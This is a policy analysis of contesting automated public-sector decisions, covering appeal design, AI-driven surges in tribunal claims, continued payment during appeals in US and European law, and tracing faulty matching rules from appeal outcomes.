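Many agencies require an internal review before an independent appeal. This review can correct many mistakes quickly. Southend-on-Sea City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* records 3,198 formal objections in 2024–25, after which the council cancelled 2,151 penalties and upheld 929. The harm comes from requiring a second request for the independent appeal, which many claimants of Personal Independence Payment never make. An agency could keep its internal review but require only one request. If it did not concede within, say, 14 days, the case would go to the independent reviewer unless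 the claimant withdrew it.

An adviser is most useful when a person cannot tell which facts matter. Tribunal staff can explain how to upload a document, but a claimant may also need someone on her side, like the charity advisers who helped the two claimants with sight loss. Published example cases are a cheaper form of help. The tribunal's adjudicators run a free website with 81 key cases on questions such as unclear signs and disabled parking badges, which has had 8,000 users since March 2024. Someone who finds a case like hers may appeal with better evidence or decide not to appeal.

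Deadlines cause particular trouble for people who never saw the notice. According to Central Bedfordshire Council's *Final parking fines appeal*, a motorist who misses the tribunal's 28-day limit cannot challenge the penalty again. Someone who objected but never received the authority's answer can apply through the county court, and an adjudicator then decides whether she still has a right to appeal. The tribunal received 3,468 cases by this route in 2025–26 and issued 2,571 directions to pay, so it seldom leads to a fresh appeal. A benefits agency should be more generous and accept a late challenge whenever the person did not receive the letter, was too ill to deal with it, or points to an error that the agency can check in its own records. It can be stricter where the evidence has since disappeared.

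An agency could open the appeal itself for people it has flagged as vulnerable. In the earlier sampling example, the agency stopped payments to 2,000 people without internet access. About 381 of those decisions were wrong, and only 30 of the people wronged appealed. At two hours each, appeals for all 2,000 would take 4,000 hours, or more than ten hours for each wrong decision. This is routine human review for a selected group, carried out after the harm has begun. If staff are going to examine these cases anyway, they should do it before the payment stops. It also depends on accurate flags, which Robodebt did not always have.

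### Who should decide

People regard an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it, according to research cited in *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021). For an automated decision, the nearest equivalent to that decision-maker is the team that runs the software and has to deliver its savings. Reviewers should have a different manager from that team and no target for upholding decisions. They do not need separate funding. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal is funded by the authorities whose penalties it reviews, but its adjudicators are independent lawyers whose appointments need the Lord Chancellor's consent.

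The reviewer also needs the original data. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that existing review processes were built to catch human errors, and asks whether a reviewer should be able to rely on the information the algorithm used. She should see that information but not assume it is true. In the claimant's case, the reviewer needs the Northgate record and a way to contact the company, and she needs to know that only a name and date of birth connected the record to the claimant. If she sees only a screen showing "undeclared earnings: £400", she can check the decision no better than a clerk confirming a queue of matches.

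A tribunal case from Nottingham shows how an appeal can fail when nobody looks beyond the evidence the driver supplies. The driver said he had used a bus lane lawfully because his car was a licensed private hire vehicle. He supplied his driver's licence, a job sheet for that journey, insurance, and a photograph of the car's current licence plate from Wolverhampton council. He had earlier sent Nottingham a photograph of an expired plate, and he never produced the vehicle licence itself. The adjudicator held that the driver had to prove the car was licensed on the day, and dismissed the appeal. An enquiry to Wolverhampton might have settled whether the car was licensed.

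Finally, the reviewer must be able to change the result and correct the record behind it. If she restores the claimant's payment for April but leaves the false match in place, the software may cut the payment again in May.

### Sending refusals to an outsider automatically

American health insurance allows a rough test of whether outside scrutiny makes internal reviewers more careful. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care (the part of Medicaid run by private insurers) and HealthCare.gov plans have no such automatic step. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares how often the largest insurers reversed refusals on appeal in 2025.

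| Market | Automatic outside review | Average overturn rate | Range among insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Yes | 67% | 40% to over 90% |
| Medicaid managed care | No | 47% | 22% to 81% |
| HealthCare.gov plans | No | 43% | 16% to 54% |

Federal inspectors have suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may review first appeals more carefully because they know an outsider will see the case if they refuse again. Centene's results fit this explanation. It reversed more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage and 54 per cent in its HealthCare.gov plans.

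The comparison is suggestive but cannot prove that automatic forwarding caused the difference. The three markets cover different patients and treatments under different rules. UnitedHealth reversed 81 per cent in Medicaid without automatic forwarding, while Kaiser Permanente reversed only 40 per cent in Medicare Advantage with it. A high rate can also result from worse initial refusals or new documents submitted on appeal. KFF had percentages but no counts of appeals for each insurer. The 67 per cent figure covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers, so it isn't comparable with the higher Medicare Advantage figure for 2024. A regulator could test the effect of automatic forwarding by introducing it for a random half of the insurers in one market.

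Forwarding also spares people a second request, so the case for it does not depend entirely on that result. But it helps only people who file a first appeal, and in 2024 patients or their doctors appealed about one in nine Medicare Advantage refusals.

### What people think of reviews

Experiments have tested whether people find a review process fair, which is a different question from whether it corrects mistakes. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a description of a fictional loan process. They varied whether the process offered explanations, human oversight and a right to contest, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel more fairly informed. They found no evidence that human oversight affected either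 rating.

This gives some support to replacing routine review with appeals, because an appeal seemed to matter more to people than a routine check. But a study of this size could easily miss a small effect of oversight, and none of the participants had actually lost a loan. Some rated their expected say and influence low even with a right to appeal. In an earlier experiment that Yurrita and colleagues cite, Vaccaro and colleagues tested several appeal designs, and none improved perceived fairness. Lyons and colleagues had also compared fairness ratings for different kinds of appeal, but that comparison cannot show whether offering an appeal makes the original process seem fairer.

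People generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that this is because a human seems easier to influence. In its online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Being able to influence the reviewer is valuable when the claimant brings new facts, but less so when it gets a persuasive person a better result than a shy one with the same facts. The research dates from 2023 or earlier, and people who now use chatbots every day may feel differently about an automated reviewer.

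### Contestability by design

An appeal process added to finished software cannot show claimants any data that the software never stored. The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 that people should therefore be able to contest a system while it is being built, including the choice of data and how the model represents them. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws on this idea and other research from 2016 to 2021 for its framework of five features and six development practices. The table applies the features to the benefits agency.

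| Feature | What it could mean for the agency |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second, independent program checks each match and sends disagreements to staff |
| Interactive control over decisions | Staff can override a match, and claimants can add missing facts |
| Explanations of system behaviour | The letter names Northgate and shows the calculation |
| Human review and intervention requests | The claimant can appeal to a person |
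| Tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties | Outsiders can examine how the matching rule performs |

The six practices are safeguards before deployment, open argument about the model during development, quality assurance during development, quality assurance after deployment, plans for reducing risk, and oversight by third parties. For the agency, open argument might mean asking claimants' groups what could go wrong with matching people by name and date of birth. One of the groups would probably point out that some people share both.

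Appeal on request is only one of the framework's eleven elements, and an agency that replaced routine review with a complaints address would have very few of the others. The researchers present the framework as a starting point for testing in particular settings, so it works better as a checklist than as evidence that a system with all eleven elements makes fewer mistakes.

A more recent proposal turns contestability into a number. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, score a system from 0 to 1 on eight properties:

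score = sum of (weight × points earned ÷ maximum points)

The scale gives explainability a weight of 0.30. Openness to contestation, traceability and built-in safeguards have 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing 0.10 each, and ease of contestation and the quality of explanations 0.07 each. In one example, hospital software that reads chest X-rays scores 0.551, even though patients have no formal way to appeal and nobody tells them of their right to contest.

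The score is so high because the formula adds the properties together. A system that nobody could challenge, with zero for both openness and ease, could still reach 0.81. The earlier formula for corrected errors multiplies its probabilities instead, so a zero at any stage means no one gets a correction. The weights are also questionable, because raising ease of contestation from 2 out of 10 to 10 would add only 0.056 to the hospital's score, while a fully explainable model would add 0.15. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the scale relies on subjective judgments and may not suit every field. An organisation could use the questions to look for gaps, but take-up and the share of errors corrected are better measures of whether people can contest its decisions.

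### Appeals that cost almost nothing to write

In April 2026 a writer in Computer Weekly said that having an AI agent appeal against a council tax band takes "one click and about 12p". Council staff still have to spend time reading the appeal. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI tools, that strains a public service. It identifies 84 likely cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 87 per cent of them, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. Requests grew more complex in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

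British institutions reported similar pressure in 2026. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the rise took place over one year and that the backlog of individual claims grew by 55 per cent to 64,000. Employment tribunals used to receive about 20 applications a year for interim relief, an urgent order that can restore a dismissed worker's pay. Most offices now receive about that many each month. The tribunals' presidents think AI is probably behind both the rise in these applications and the growing complexity of claims.

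Caseloads in higher courts have risen too. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) count 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026 for a court to review whether a public decision was lawful, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. Guy and Tomlinson also report rising demand on ombudsmen. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that many public servants blame chatbots for longer and more frequent complaints.

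These accounts show that caseloads have grown, but not how much of the growth is due to AI. Judicial review was busier in the mid-2010s, before chatbots. An employment lawyer told Scottish Legal News that the tribunals had been short of resources for years and that AI was not the main cause of delay. Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if an official or another reputable source had blamed AI. Some of the caseloads they studied began rising before ChatGPT appeared.

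The Traffic Penalty Tribunal is an exception. It is free and online, and motorists can write whatever they want, yet its total caseload fell by nearly 2 per cent in 2025–26. Parking appeals rose by 15 per cent, and motorists lost more appeals overall than the year before, so AI may be having some effect. But the penalties are small and the disputes usually depend on one fact. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest pressure where a successful claim is worth a lot of money and the difficulty of applying used to deter people. Disputes over benefits and debts often meet both conditions.

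More appeals would reduce the main weakness of appeal on request if AI helped wronged people who would otherwise have stayed silent. The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 adverse decisions, 10,000 of them wrong, and assumes that AI triples the number of appeals.

| | Well-founded appeals | Unfounded appeals | Staff hours | Errors corrected | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
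| Before | 1,050 | 1,800 | 5,700 | 840 | 7 |
| Both kinds triple | 3,150 | 5,400 | 17,100 | 2,520 | 7 |
| Both triple and take twice as long to read | 3,150 | 5,400 | 34,200 | 2,520 | 14 |
| Only unfounded appeals triple | 1,050 | 5,400 | 12,900 | 840 | 15 |
| Routine review, for comparison | – | – | 33,333 | 3,000 | 11 |

In the second row, appeals correct almost as many errors as routine review in about half the hours. In the third and fourth rows, they take more hours per correction than routine review. An agency therefore needs to know whether the extra appeals are well founded and how long they take to read, which it can't learn by counting appeals.

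### Ways to keep up

The fastest response is to make appealing harder again, for instance by charging a fee. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added such obstacles in 17 per cent of their cases. They warn that these measures deter poor people and those with weak digital skills the most. A fee also does not make the remaining appeals any shorter. An agency that relies on appeals instead of routine review would discourage the only people who tell it about its mistakes. A limit of one open appeal per decision is less harmful, and the tribunal's PIN makes it easy to enforce.

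A 300-word limit would keep opening statements short and still leave enough room for most factual disputes, as long as people can attach evidence and ask for more space. A rigid limit would hurt someone who has a complicated medical history or finds it hard to pick out what matters.

Templates can make reading even quicker. If the form asked "Which fact is wrong?" and "How do you know?", the claimant would give a usable answer in two lines, whether or not a chatbot helped her write it. If she telephones, staff can fill in the same fields. The agency should keep an open text box for problems the template does not cover, because the software's designers may have overlooked them too.

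Governments had introduced their own AI tools in a quarter of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly for a single step. A program could find the disputed fact in a 60-page submission, group appeals about the same employer and move urgent cases to the front. It could also grant an appeal when the records clearly support the claimant. It should not reject one, because the claimant would then have had two automated decisions and no human review. A summary can also do harm if it leaves out a crucial sentence, so reviewers should have the original text beside it, and someone should regularly check a sample of summaries against the originals.

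Hiring more reviewers is the most direct remedy. The agency in the example could fund them from the 33,333 staff hours it freed by dropping routine review, which is nearly twice what it needs for appeals when both kinds triple. If it has already assigned those hours to other work and still has only 5,700 hours for appeals, it will end the year with 5,700 cases unheard, which is two years' work. An agency should therefore set aside part of the savings for appeals before it drops routine review.

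Preventing errors would help the people they harm more than any of this, but it would not shorten the queue much. If better software cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 7, well-founded appeals would fall from 1,050 to 735, but total appeals would fall by only about a tenth, because most appeals in the example are against correct decisions. To reduce those appeals, the agency would have to show people why the decision was right, ideally in the first letter.

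## Keeping payments going and halting enforcement while an appeal is pending

When there is a backlog of appeals, a claimant whose benefit stopped in April may not get a decision until the summer. If she loses her flat in the meantime, paying her the arrears later will not get it back. A stay is a rule or order that prevents this harm by stopping a decision from taking effect until someone has decided the challenge. It keeps the old payment going after a benefit cut, and in debt cases it stops the organisation from making deductions, taking tax refunds or sending in collectors.

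### Goldberg and the right to be paid while waiting

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is the best-known ruling on continuing payments during an appeal. The case was brought by New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to. A caseworker first discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. The city then sent her a letter giving her seven days to ask a senior official to review the file on paper. If that official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. She could have a full hearing in person only afterwards, with arrears if she won. State rules required a hearing within ten working days and a decision within another twelve, but officials did not keep to these limits.

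The Court held that a hearing after benefits had been cut came too late. Stopping welfare could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone who has to find food every day would struggle to argue with the welfare office. The Court accepted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people, but thought that prompt hearings could limit the cost. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it had never owed, even to people who had committed fraud.

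*Goldberg* requires a hearing before a cut only if the recipient wants one. A footnote adds that a state which continues benefits until the later, full hearing does not need to hold an earlier one. Appeal on request can therefore satisfy the ruling as long as payments continue during the appeal.

### Mathews and the cost of more procedure

Six years later the Court declined to extend this protection to Social Security disability benefits. The agency had decided that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. He could respond in writing before his payments ended and have a full hearing afterwards, which the Court considered sufficient. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs three factors:

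1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of more safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

In weighing the worker's interest, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on need, so a worker who loses them may have other income or be able to claim welfare. The evidence also consists mostly of doctors' written reports, which makes an oral hearing less valuable. The Court expected most people to appeal if full payments continued, and warned that the cost might leave less money for deserving claimants.

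The parties also disagreed about the risk of error, offering reversal rates from 3.3 per cent overall to 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsideration decisions. The Court gave these figures limited weight because appellants could submit new evidence, and 30 to 40 per cent of appealed cases in fiscal 1973 involved a new medical examination.

An agency that has sampled its decisions can apply the test with better figures. In the earlier worked example, 10 per cent of all automated decisions were wrong, but 37 per cent of the appealed ones were. Only appellants receive a stay, so the second figure is the relevant one. If the decisions stop a means-tested benefit, the private interest is as strong as in *Goldberg*, and an appellant can supply facts that the file lacks. The government's burden is that 63 of every 100 stays go to people who aren't entitled to the money. For a benefit that pays for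 food and rent, these figures favour a stay.

The balance changes if the software is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If people appeal at the same rates as before, about 5 per cent of appeals are well founded, so 19 of every 20 stays go to ineligible people. A stay may still be right for essential income, but the appeal needs to be decided quickly to keep the cost down.

The error rate used in the *Mathews* test has to count wrong outcomes. Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases* (2026) reports that inspectors found errors in 168 of 225 cases referred for possible benefit sanctions. An agency could not use that 75 per cent rate in the test, because a mistake in handling a case does not prove that the person should have kept the money.

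### Current American rules

Congress later let disability claimants keep receiving payments during an appeal, which the Constitution did not guarantee. The rules now vary by programme and by the reason for the cut. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a means-tested benefit for older, blind and disabled people. Disability Insurance covers workers who have paid contributions, and SNAP helps people buy food.

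| Type of cut | Deadline to avoid an interruption | Does the person have to request payment? | When continued payment ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, non-medical reason | 10 days after receiving the notice | No | First appeal decision |
| SSI or Disability Insurance, medical reason | 10 days after receiving the notice | Yes, on a signed form | Judge's decision, if the person appeals that far |
| Medicaid | Before the cut takes effect, usually at least 10 days after the notice | No | Hearing decision, normally due within 90 days |
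| SNAP | Within the notice period, at least 10 days from mailing | No | Hearing decision, due within 60 days, or the end of the current award |

Someone who misses the 10-day deadline for an SSI cut made for non-medical reasons can have the full payment reinstated by appealing within 60 days, according to the Social Security Administration's *Due Process Protections* (2025). The regulation, the Social Security Administration's *Notice of intended action affecting recipient's payment status*, still sets a 10-day deadline unless the person has a good reason for being late. A court-approved settlement extended the period in April 2023, according to Nassau Suffolk Law Services. The longer period does not apply to cuts made for medical reasons, according to the Social Security Administration's *Due Process Requirements* (2025).

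The Social Security Administration also forbids staff to suggest that anyone give up continued payment in a non-medical case. People can waive it, but only in writing and on their own initiative, and they can change their minds before the first appeal decision. These rules guard against the kind of phone call that nearly ended two British claimants' challenges. Similarly, SNAP's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) treats an unclear form as a request for continued benefits.

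The most worrying exception for automated systems covers disputes about the rule itself. *Maintaining services*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a state stop Medicaid services before the appeal is decided if the hearing establishes that the only issue is one of law or policy. This avoids paying thousands of people who merely dislike a change in the law. But a claimant who argues that the software applies an unlawful rule could also lose her protection, even though that fault may affect everyone the software assesses. If a similar exception had applied to Robodebt, people who disputed their earnings figures would have had a stay, but those who argued only that income averaging was illegal might not have.

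Appellants who lose may have to repay what they received. Medicaid agencies may recover the cost of services that continued only because of the appeal, and SNAP agencies must establish a claim for the excess benefits. If a medical appeal fails, the continued cash payments count as overpayments, though the Social Security Administration (2023) sends no overpayment notice until the person has exhausted the appeal. Instructions from the Social Security Administration (2026) refer to withholding 50 per cent of a benefit to recover an overpayment, and people can request a lower rate, instalments or a waiver.

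### Suspensive effect in Germany and France

In Germany, a challenge normally has suspensive effect, meaning the authority cannot carry out its decision until the challenge is over. Section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure makes exceptions for taxes and other public charges, urgent police measures, and cases that another statute exempts. An authority can also order immediate enforcement if it explains why the public interest requires it.

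One of those other statutes, section 39 of Book II of the Social Code, removes the protection from many people who need it most. Under it, an objection does not suspend a decision to withdraw or reduce basic income support for jobseekers, and the claimant has to ask a social court to restore the suspension. German law protects these claimants better against repaying past benefits than against losing current income, because an objection does suspend a repayment demand, which is not among the exceptions listed in section 39.

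French administrative courts apply the opposite rule, under which a challenge does not suspend a decision. A judge can suspend a decision if the case is urgent and there is serious doubt about the decision's legality. Article L. 262-46 of the social action code makes an exception for overpayments of the minimum income benefit, the *revenu de solidarité active*. Disputing the repayment demand, or asking for the debt to be reduced or cancelled, suspends recovery, and so do later appeals. The suspension does not restart current benefit payments.

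An automatic stay is easiest to justify for debts because the agency pays nothing out. Waiting six months to collect £5,000 costs the agency £125 if it could have earned 5 per cent a year on the money, and there is some risk that the person will be unable to pay later. An agency should not collect a disputed debt until the appeal is over. It should also check that the person received the notice before it collects, as Deanna Amato's Robodebt case showed.

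### Who gets the stay

A stay on application is the cheapest design. The person asks a judge or reviewer to suspend the decision, and usually has to show that the case is urgent and has some merit. This suits large, unusual disputes between parties with lawyers, but it works badly for benefits because a claimant who has just lost her income has to argue for the stay, with evidence, before anyone hears her appeal.

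An automatic stay on appeal removes that step. SNAP comes close to this design, since a timely appeal is enough unless the household declines continued benefits. But households can lose this protection because the deadline is short. If the letter takes five days to arrive, they may have only five days to appeal before their food benefits fall, and a person who opens it a week late may have to show a good reason for the delay. The agency should therefore reinstate payments after a late appeal too, as SSI does for non-medical cuts. It could also ask questions before it suspends payments, as HMRC did in its second Child Benefit rollout.

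Neither design helps people who never appeal. An agency can help them by automatically pausing every decision of a given type once it suspects that those decisions share a fault. Australia has paused some benefit cancellations in this way. The drawback is that such a pause also stops many correct decisions.

Suppose all 100,000 adverse decisions a year in the earlier example stop a payment of £600 a month. If the agency automatically kept paying people who appealed, in an average month it would protect about 88 wronged people and pay 150 ineligible ones, at a cost of £90,000 for each month of waiting. If it paused every stop, whether or not the person appealed, it would protect 833 wronged people, about ten times as many, but pay 7,500 ineligible ones, at a cost of £4.5 million a month, fifty times as much.

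The agency can improve that ratio by defining the type narrowly. If the suspected fault is matching wages by name and date of birth alone, it can pause only the stops that relied on such a match. A tribunal or auditor should also be able to order a pause. Funding rules can help, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal financial participation* lets states claim federal Medicaid money for services that continue during an appeal and for extending the benefit of a decision to others in the same situation.

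A stay also has to cover whatever depends on the payment. Scotland pays Short-Term Assistance to people who challenge a reduction in a disability benefit, some of whom use that benefit to lease a car through the Motability scheme. Citizens Advice Scotland's *Insights into Adult Disability Payment* (2026) reports that the assistance does not automatically go to the scheme's provider, so advisers have to negotiate an arrangement each time to stop people from losing their cars.

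### The cost of paying people who lose

Suppose 1,000 people appeal against an automated decision to stop their payments, and the agency keeps paying each of them £600 a month until their appeal is decided. The only extra cost is the money paid to people who lose, because the agency would owe the winners the same amount in arrears.

The table uses two assumed rates of well-founded appeals, 17 and 34 per cent. These are the shares of SSI and Disability Insurance medical cut-offs, respectively, that judges did not uphold, according to *Statutory Benefit Continuation During the Appeals Process for Medical Cessations* (2017), by the Social Security Administration (SSA) Office of the Inspector General. The other inputs are invented. The agency recovers nothing from appellants who lose. Going without the benefit for three months does each wronged household £3,000 of harm through borrowing, late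 fees and missed necessities. After twelve months the harm is £18,000, because some households have lost their homes.

| Well-founded appeals | Wait | Paid to ineligible people | Harm avoided | Harm per wronged household needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 3 months | £1.49m | £0.51m | £8,800 |
| 34% | 3 months | £1.19m | £1.02m | £3,500 |
| 17% | 12 months | £5.98m | £3.06m | £35,200 |
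| 34% | 12 months | £4.75m | £6.12m | £14,000 |

On these assumptions, continued payment is justified on cost alone only in the last row. But counting every pound paid to an ineligible person as a loss is too strict, because the money goes to people who are often poor and the agency may recover some of it. If the government counted only half of that money as a loss, continued payment would be justified in every row except the first. An agency can replace the harm figures with its own estimate and compare it with the last column.

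Faster decisions save more than withholding payments from a few doubtful appellants. Cutting the wait from twelve months to three saves between £3,600 and £4,500 per appeal, far more than the cost of the two hours of reviewer time assumed earlier. In the American audit, appeals took an average of 766 days for Disability Insurance and 831 for SSI, against targets totalling 394. The SSA Office of the Inspector General projected overpayments of $682.5 million to people who were paid during an appeal and lost, about $336 million of which would have been avoided by meeting the targets. A shorter first stage is possible. Social Security Scotland took a median of 49 days to reconsider a disputed decision, according to its *Adult Disability Payment statistics to 31 July 2025* (2025).

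### How many people use continued payment and later owe money

The best figures come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Statutory Benefit Continuation for Disability Beneficiaries* (2023), which covers medical appeals decided between March 2018 and February 2022. Officials rather than software make these decisions, but the figures show how people use the option to keep receiving payments during an appeal. Of 368,612 people who appealed, about 36,400 received no payments while they waited, so roughly nine in ten received at least some.

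Of those who were paid, 159,706 lost their appeals, or 43 per cent of everyone who appealed and about 48 per cent of those paid. They had received about $1.9 billion in SSI, an average of some $14,500 per recipient, and $756 million in Disability Insurance, an average of some $26,000. An older audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General found a similar split by value, estimating that about $43.9 million of the $86.4 million in Disability Insurance paid during appeals decided between 2002 and 2004 became overpayments.

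The 2023 audit estimates that about 20,000 people who asked for continued payments did not get all they were due, a shortfall of almost $298 million. Most of them were paid for part of the appeal. One man returned every form on time, but an employee's mistake cost him and his child more than $17,000. The inspectors recommended a separate form and, if feasible, letting people choose continued payment online or by telephone. Software that can stop a payment automatically should also be able to restart it when an appeal arrives.

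In Scotland, 3,215 cases had received Short-Term Assistance by July 2025, while 6,620 reviews had reduced an award. Social Security Scotland does not report how many of those reductions were challenged, so take-up cannot be calculated from these figures. Demand seems to be growing, since Citizens Advice Scotland advised more than twice as many people about the assistance in early 2026 as a year earlier.

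### Appealing for the money

The Court in *Mathews* expected people to appeal just to keep receiving payments. They have an incentive to do so, because even someone certain to lose gains £1,800 from a three-month wait, and a duty to repay will not deter a person who has no money. If continued payment doubled the number of unfounded appeals in the table's first row, the agency would pay almost £3 million to ineligible people without preventing any more harm.

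In the American figures, about half of the people who received payments during their appeals apparently kept their benefits, which does not suggest that most appeals are hopeless. But the figures cannot show how many of those who lost had appealed only to keep receiving the money. One way to find out is to examine what happened when the SSI deadline was extended from 10 to 60 days. If the longer deadline mainly attracted people seeking delay, appeals should have risen and the share that succeeded should have fallen.

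Deciding appeals quickly is the best protection against hopeless appeals, because it shortens the time they can keep payments going or delay enforcement without making honest appeals harder to bring. An agency can hear the weakest cases first, as long as a person decides them. SNAP lets a hearing official end continued benefits early if the only issue is one of federal law or regulation and the household's argument is invalid.

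### The debt left after a lost appeal

Continued payment can harm the people it is meant to help. A person who honestly believed she was still disabled may owe $14,500 after waiting more than two years for a judge. The agency may also recover little of the money. By August 2016 it had collected only 4 per cent of the Disability Insurance overpayments in the 2017 audit and 2 per cent of the SSI overpayments. The final recovery was probably higher, because some of those debts were recent and the agency was still collecting others.

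Pursuing small debts may not even pay for itself. Empire Justice Center's *OIG Report* (2026) describes an audit which found that the Social Security Administration often spent more collecting low-value overpayments than it recovered. The agency had $23 billion in uncollected overpayments from all causes at the end of fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overpayments in the Social Security Administration's Programs*.

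The simplest remedy is to make people who lose their appeals repay only what they received during the time the appeal should have taken. If the target is 394 days and the agency takes 831, more than half of the debt results from the extra time. The agency could cancel that part unless the appellant caused the delay. It can already consider waiving the debt of someone who appealed in good faith, but that person has to go through another procedure.

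Before they choose, people should also know how much they might owe. The notice can give the amount after three months and after a year, and each payment can come with a running total. People should also be able to accept only part of what they are offered. In American medical appeals, for instance, someone can keep Medicare coverage and decline the cash. The agency must then follow that choice, but the 2023 audit found that it sometimes didn't. One person asked for Medicare only and still received more than $14,000 in cash, which became a debt.

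### Decisions with no payment to preserve

If the software refuses someone's first application, a stay cannot help, because there is no earlier payment to continue. The harm can be just as serious as when an existing payment stops. Citizens Advice Scotland describes a terminally ill man who applied for a disability benefit in May 2025, was refused and appealed. He did not receive an award until March 2026, two months after his terminal illness was confirmed.

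The same problem can arise partway through an appeal. SNAP benefits run for a fixed period, and payments continued during an appeal stop when that period ends, even if the appeal is still pending. The household then has to apply again. An agency could avoid this by extending the old award until the appeal is decided.

For first applications, the nearest substitute for a stay is a very fast review. A household refused emergency processing of its SNAP application can meet with the agency within two working days. Medicaid agencies must normally decide urgent eligibility appeals within seven working days. An agency could also make a provisional payment when the applicant's documents support the claim and the only obstacle is a disputed record, such as one showing another woman's wages. Paying everyone who appeals a refusal would be much harder to justify, because anyone could then get money by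 applying, being refused and appealing.

An agency that can offer neither a fast review nor a provisional payment should have a person check refusals of essential benefits before they take effect, as the Department for Work and Pensions does for Universal Credit advances.

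## Using appeals and random checks to find faults in the system

When the benefits claimant wins her appeal, the agency removes Northgate's wages from her record and pays what it owes her. An ordinary appeal fixes only that outcome. The rule that matched people by name and date of birth stays in use, and next month it may attach a stranger's earnings to someone else's record. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a second look at a decision needs remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules".

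Fixing the rule could change the comparison with routine review. In the earlier worked example, appeals corrected 840 of 10,000 errors and routine review caught 3,000. Suppose a share *s* of the errors comes from shared faults, and that after a successful appeal the agency traces and corrects every decision the same fault affected. The number of errors corrected is then:

errors corrected = 840 × (1 − *s*) + 10,000 × *s*

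Appeals match routine review once *s* reaches about 24 per cent. If shared faults cause half of the errors, appeals correct 5,420. Caseworkers doing routine review could also report faults for the agency to trace, but an agency that has dropped routine review depends on appeals and its own checks to find faults.

### How the faulty rule survives

An agency that expects to lose can concede before the hearing. The claimant gets her money sooner, but nobody rules on whether the data-matching method is sound. If the agency records only that it conceded, it could settle fifty cases about the same rule without noticing the connection. Records that say only "allowed" or "dismissed" have the same problem, and Robodebt cases had no label linking them.

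When rulings are unpublished, people outside the agency do not find out about the fault. A claimant's adviser cannot cite a ruling she has never seen, so each appellant has to prove the same fault again.

An agency can also obey a ruling in one person's case but decline to apply it to anyone else. Lawyers call this non-acquiescence, a term familiar from American disputes over Social Security in the 1980s. The department behind Robodebt did it quietly, by not appealing the rulings against it. Carney describes the British government doing it openly when it refused, after adverse findings, to change how Universal Credit assigns earnings to payment periods. The method made entitlements fluctuate sharply for people with irregular pay, but the government argued successfully that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

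Agencies have a reasonable argument for some non-acquiescence, because tribunal members disagree with one another, as they did over income averaging, and an agency cannot follow two contradictory rulings. Australian officials have long complained that tribunal decisions were inconsistent, and have often treated each decision as applying only to its own facts. But an agency that thinks a ruling is wrong can appeal it. The law could give the agency a fixed time to either appeal the ruling or apply it to everyone, and require it to suspend cuts and debt collection under the disputed rule until a higher body decides.

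### From one appeal to everyone affected

An agency can make the repair part of its normal procedure:

1. Tag each decision with the rule, software version and data source behind it, and add the reason for the result if someone appeals.
2. Publish appeal outcomes with names removed.
3. Decide in advance how many reversals will halt a rule.
4. After a halt, find every decision with the same tag and reopen it without waiting for requests.
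5. Report publicly on each rule's decisions, appeals, reversals, halts and reopened cases.

The claimant's tag might read "wage match, version 3, employer returns, name and date of birth only". The software should attach a tag to every decision as it makes it, because if staff tag only appealed decisions, the agency will know that the rule is faulty but not who else it harmed. The reason for a reversal also matters. A wage record that belonged to someone else points to a fault in the matching, while a payslip that arrived late may not. The agency has to count concessions and corrections made by telephone as reversals, or it will miss most of the evidence.

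When an agency halts a rule, it stops using the rule to make adverse decisions and stops enforcing those already made. Some of those decisions may still be correct. If the agency holds a unique identifier showing that the wages belong to someone else, it can correct the record and pay the arrears without asking the claimant for anything. In other cases it may have to contact her.

### Telling a fault from bad luck

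Reversals vary from month to month even when nothing has changed. Suppose a rule normally produces 60 decided appeals a month, of which 30 per cent succeed. The agency should expect 18 reversals, with a standard deviation of:

√(60 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 3.5

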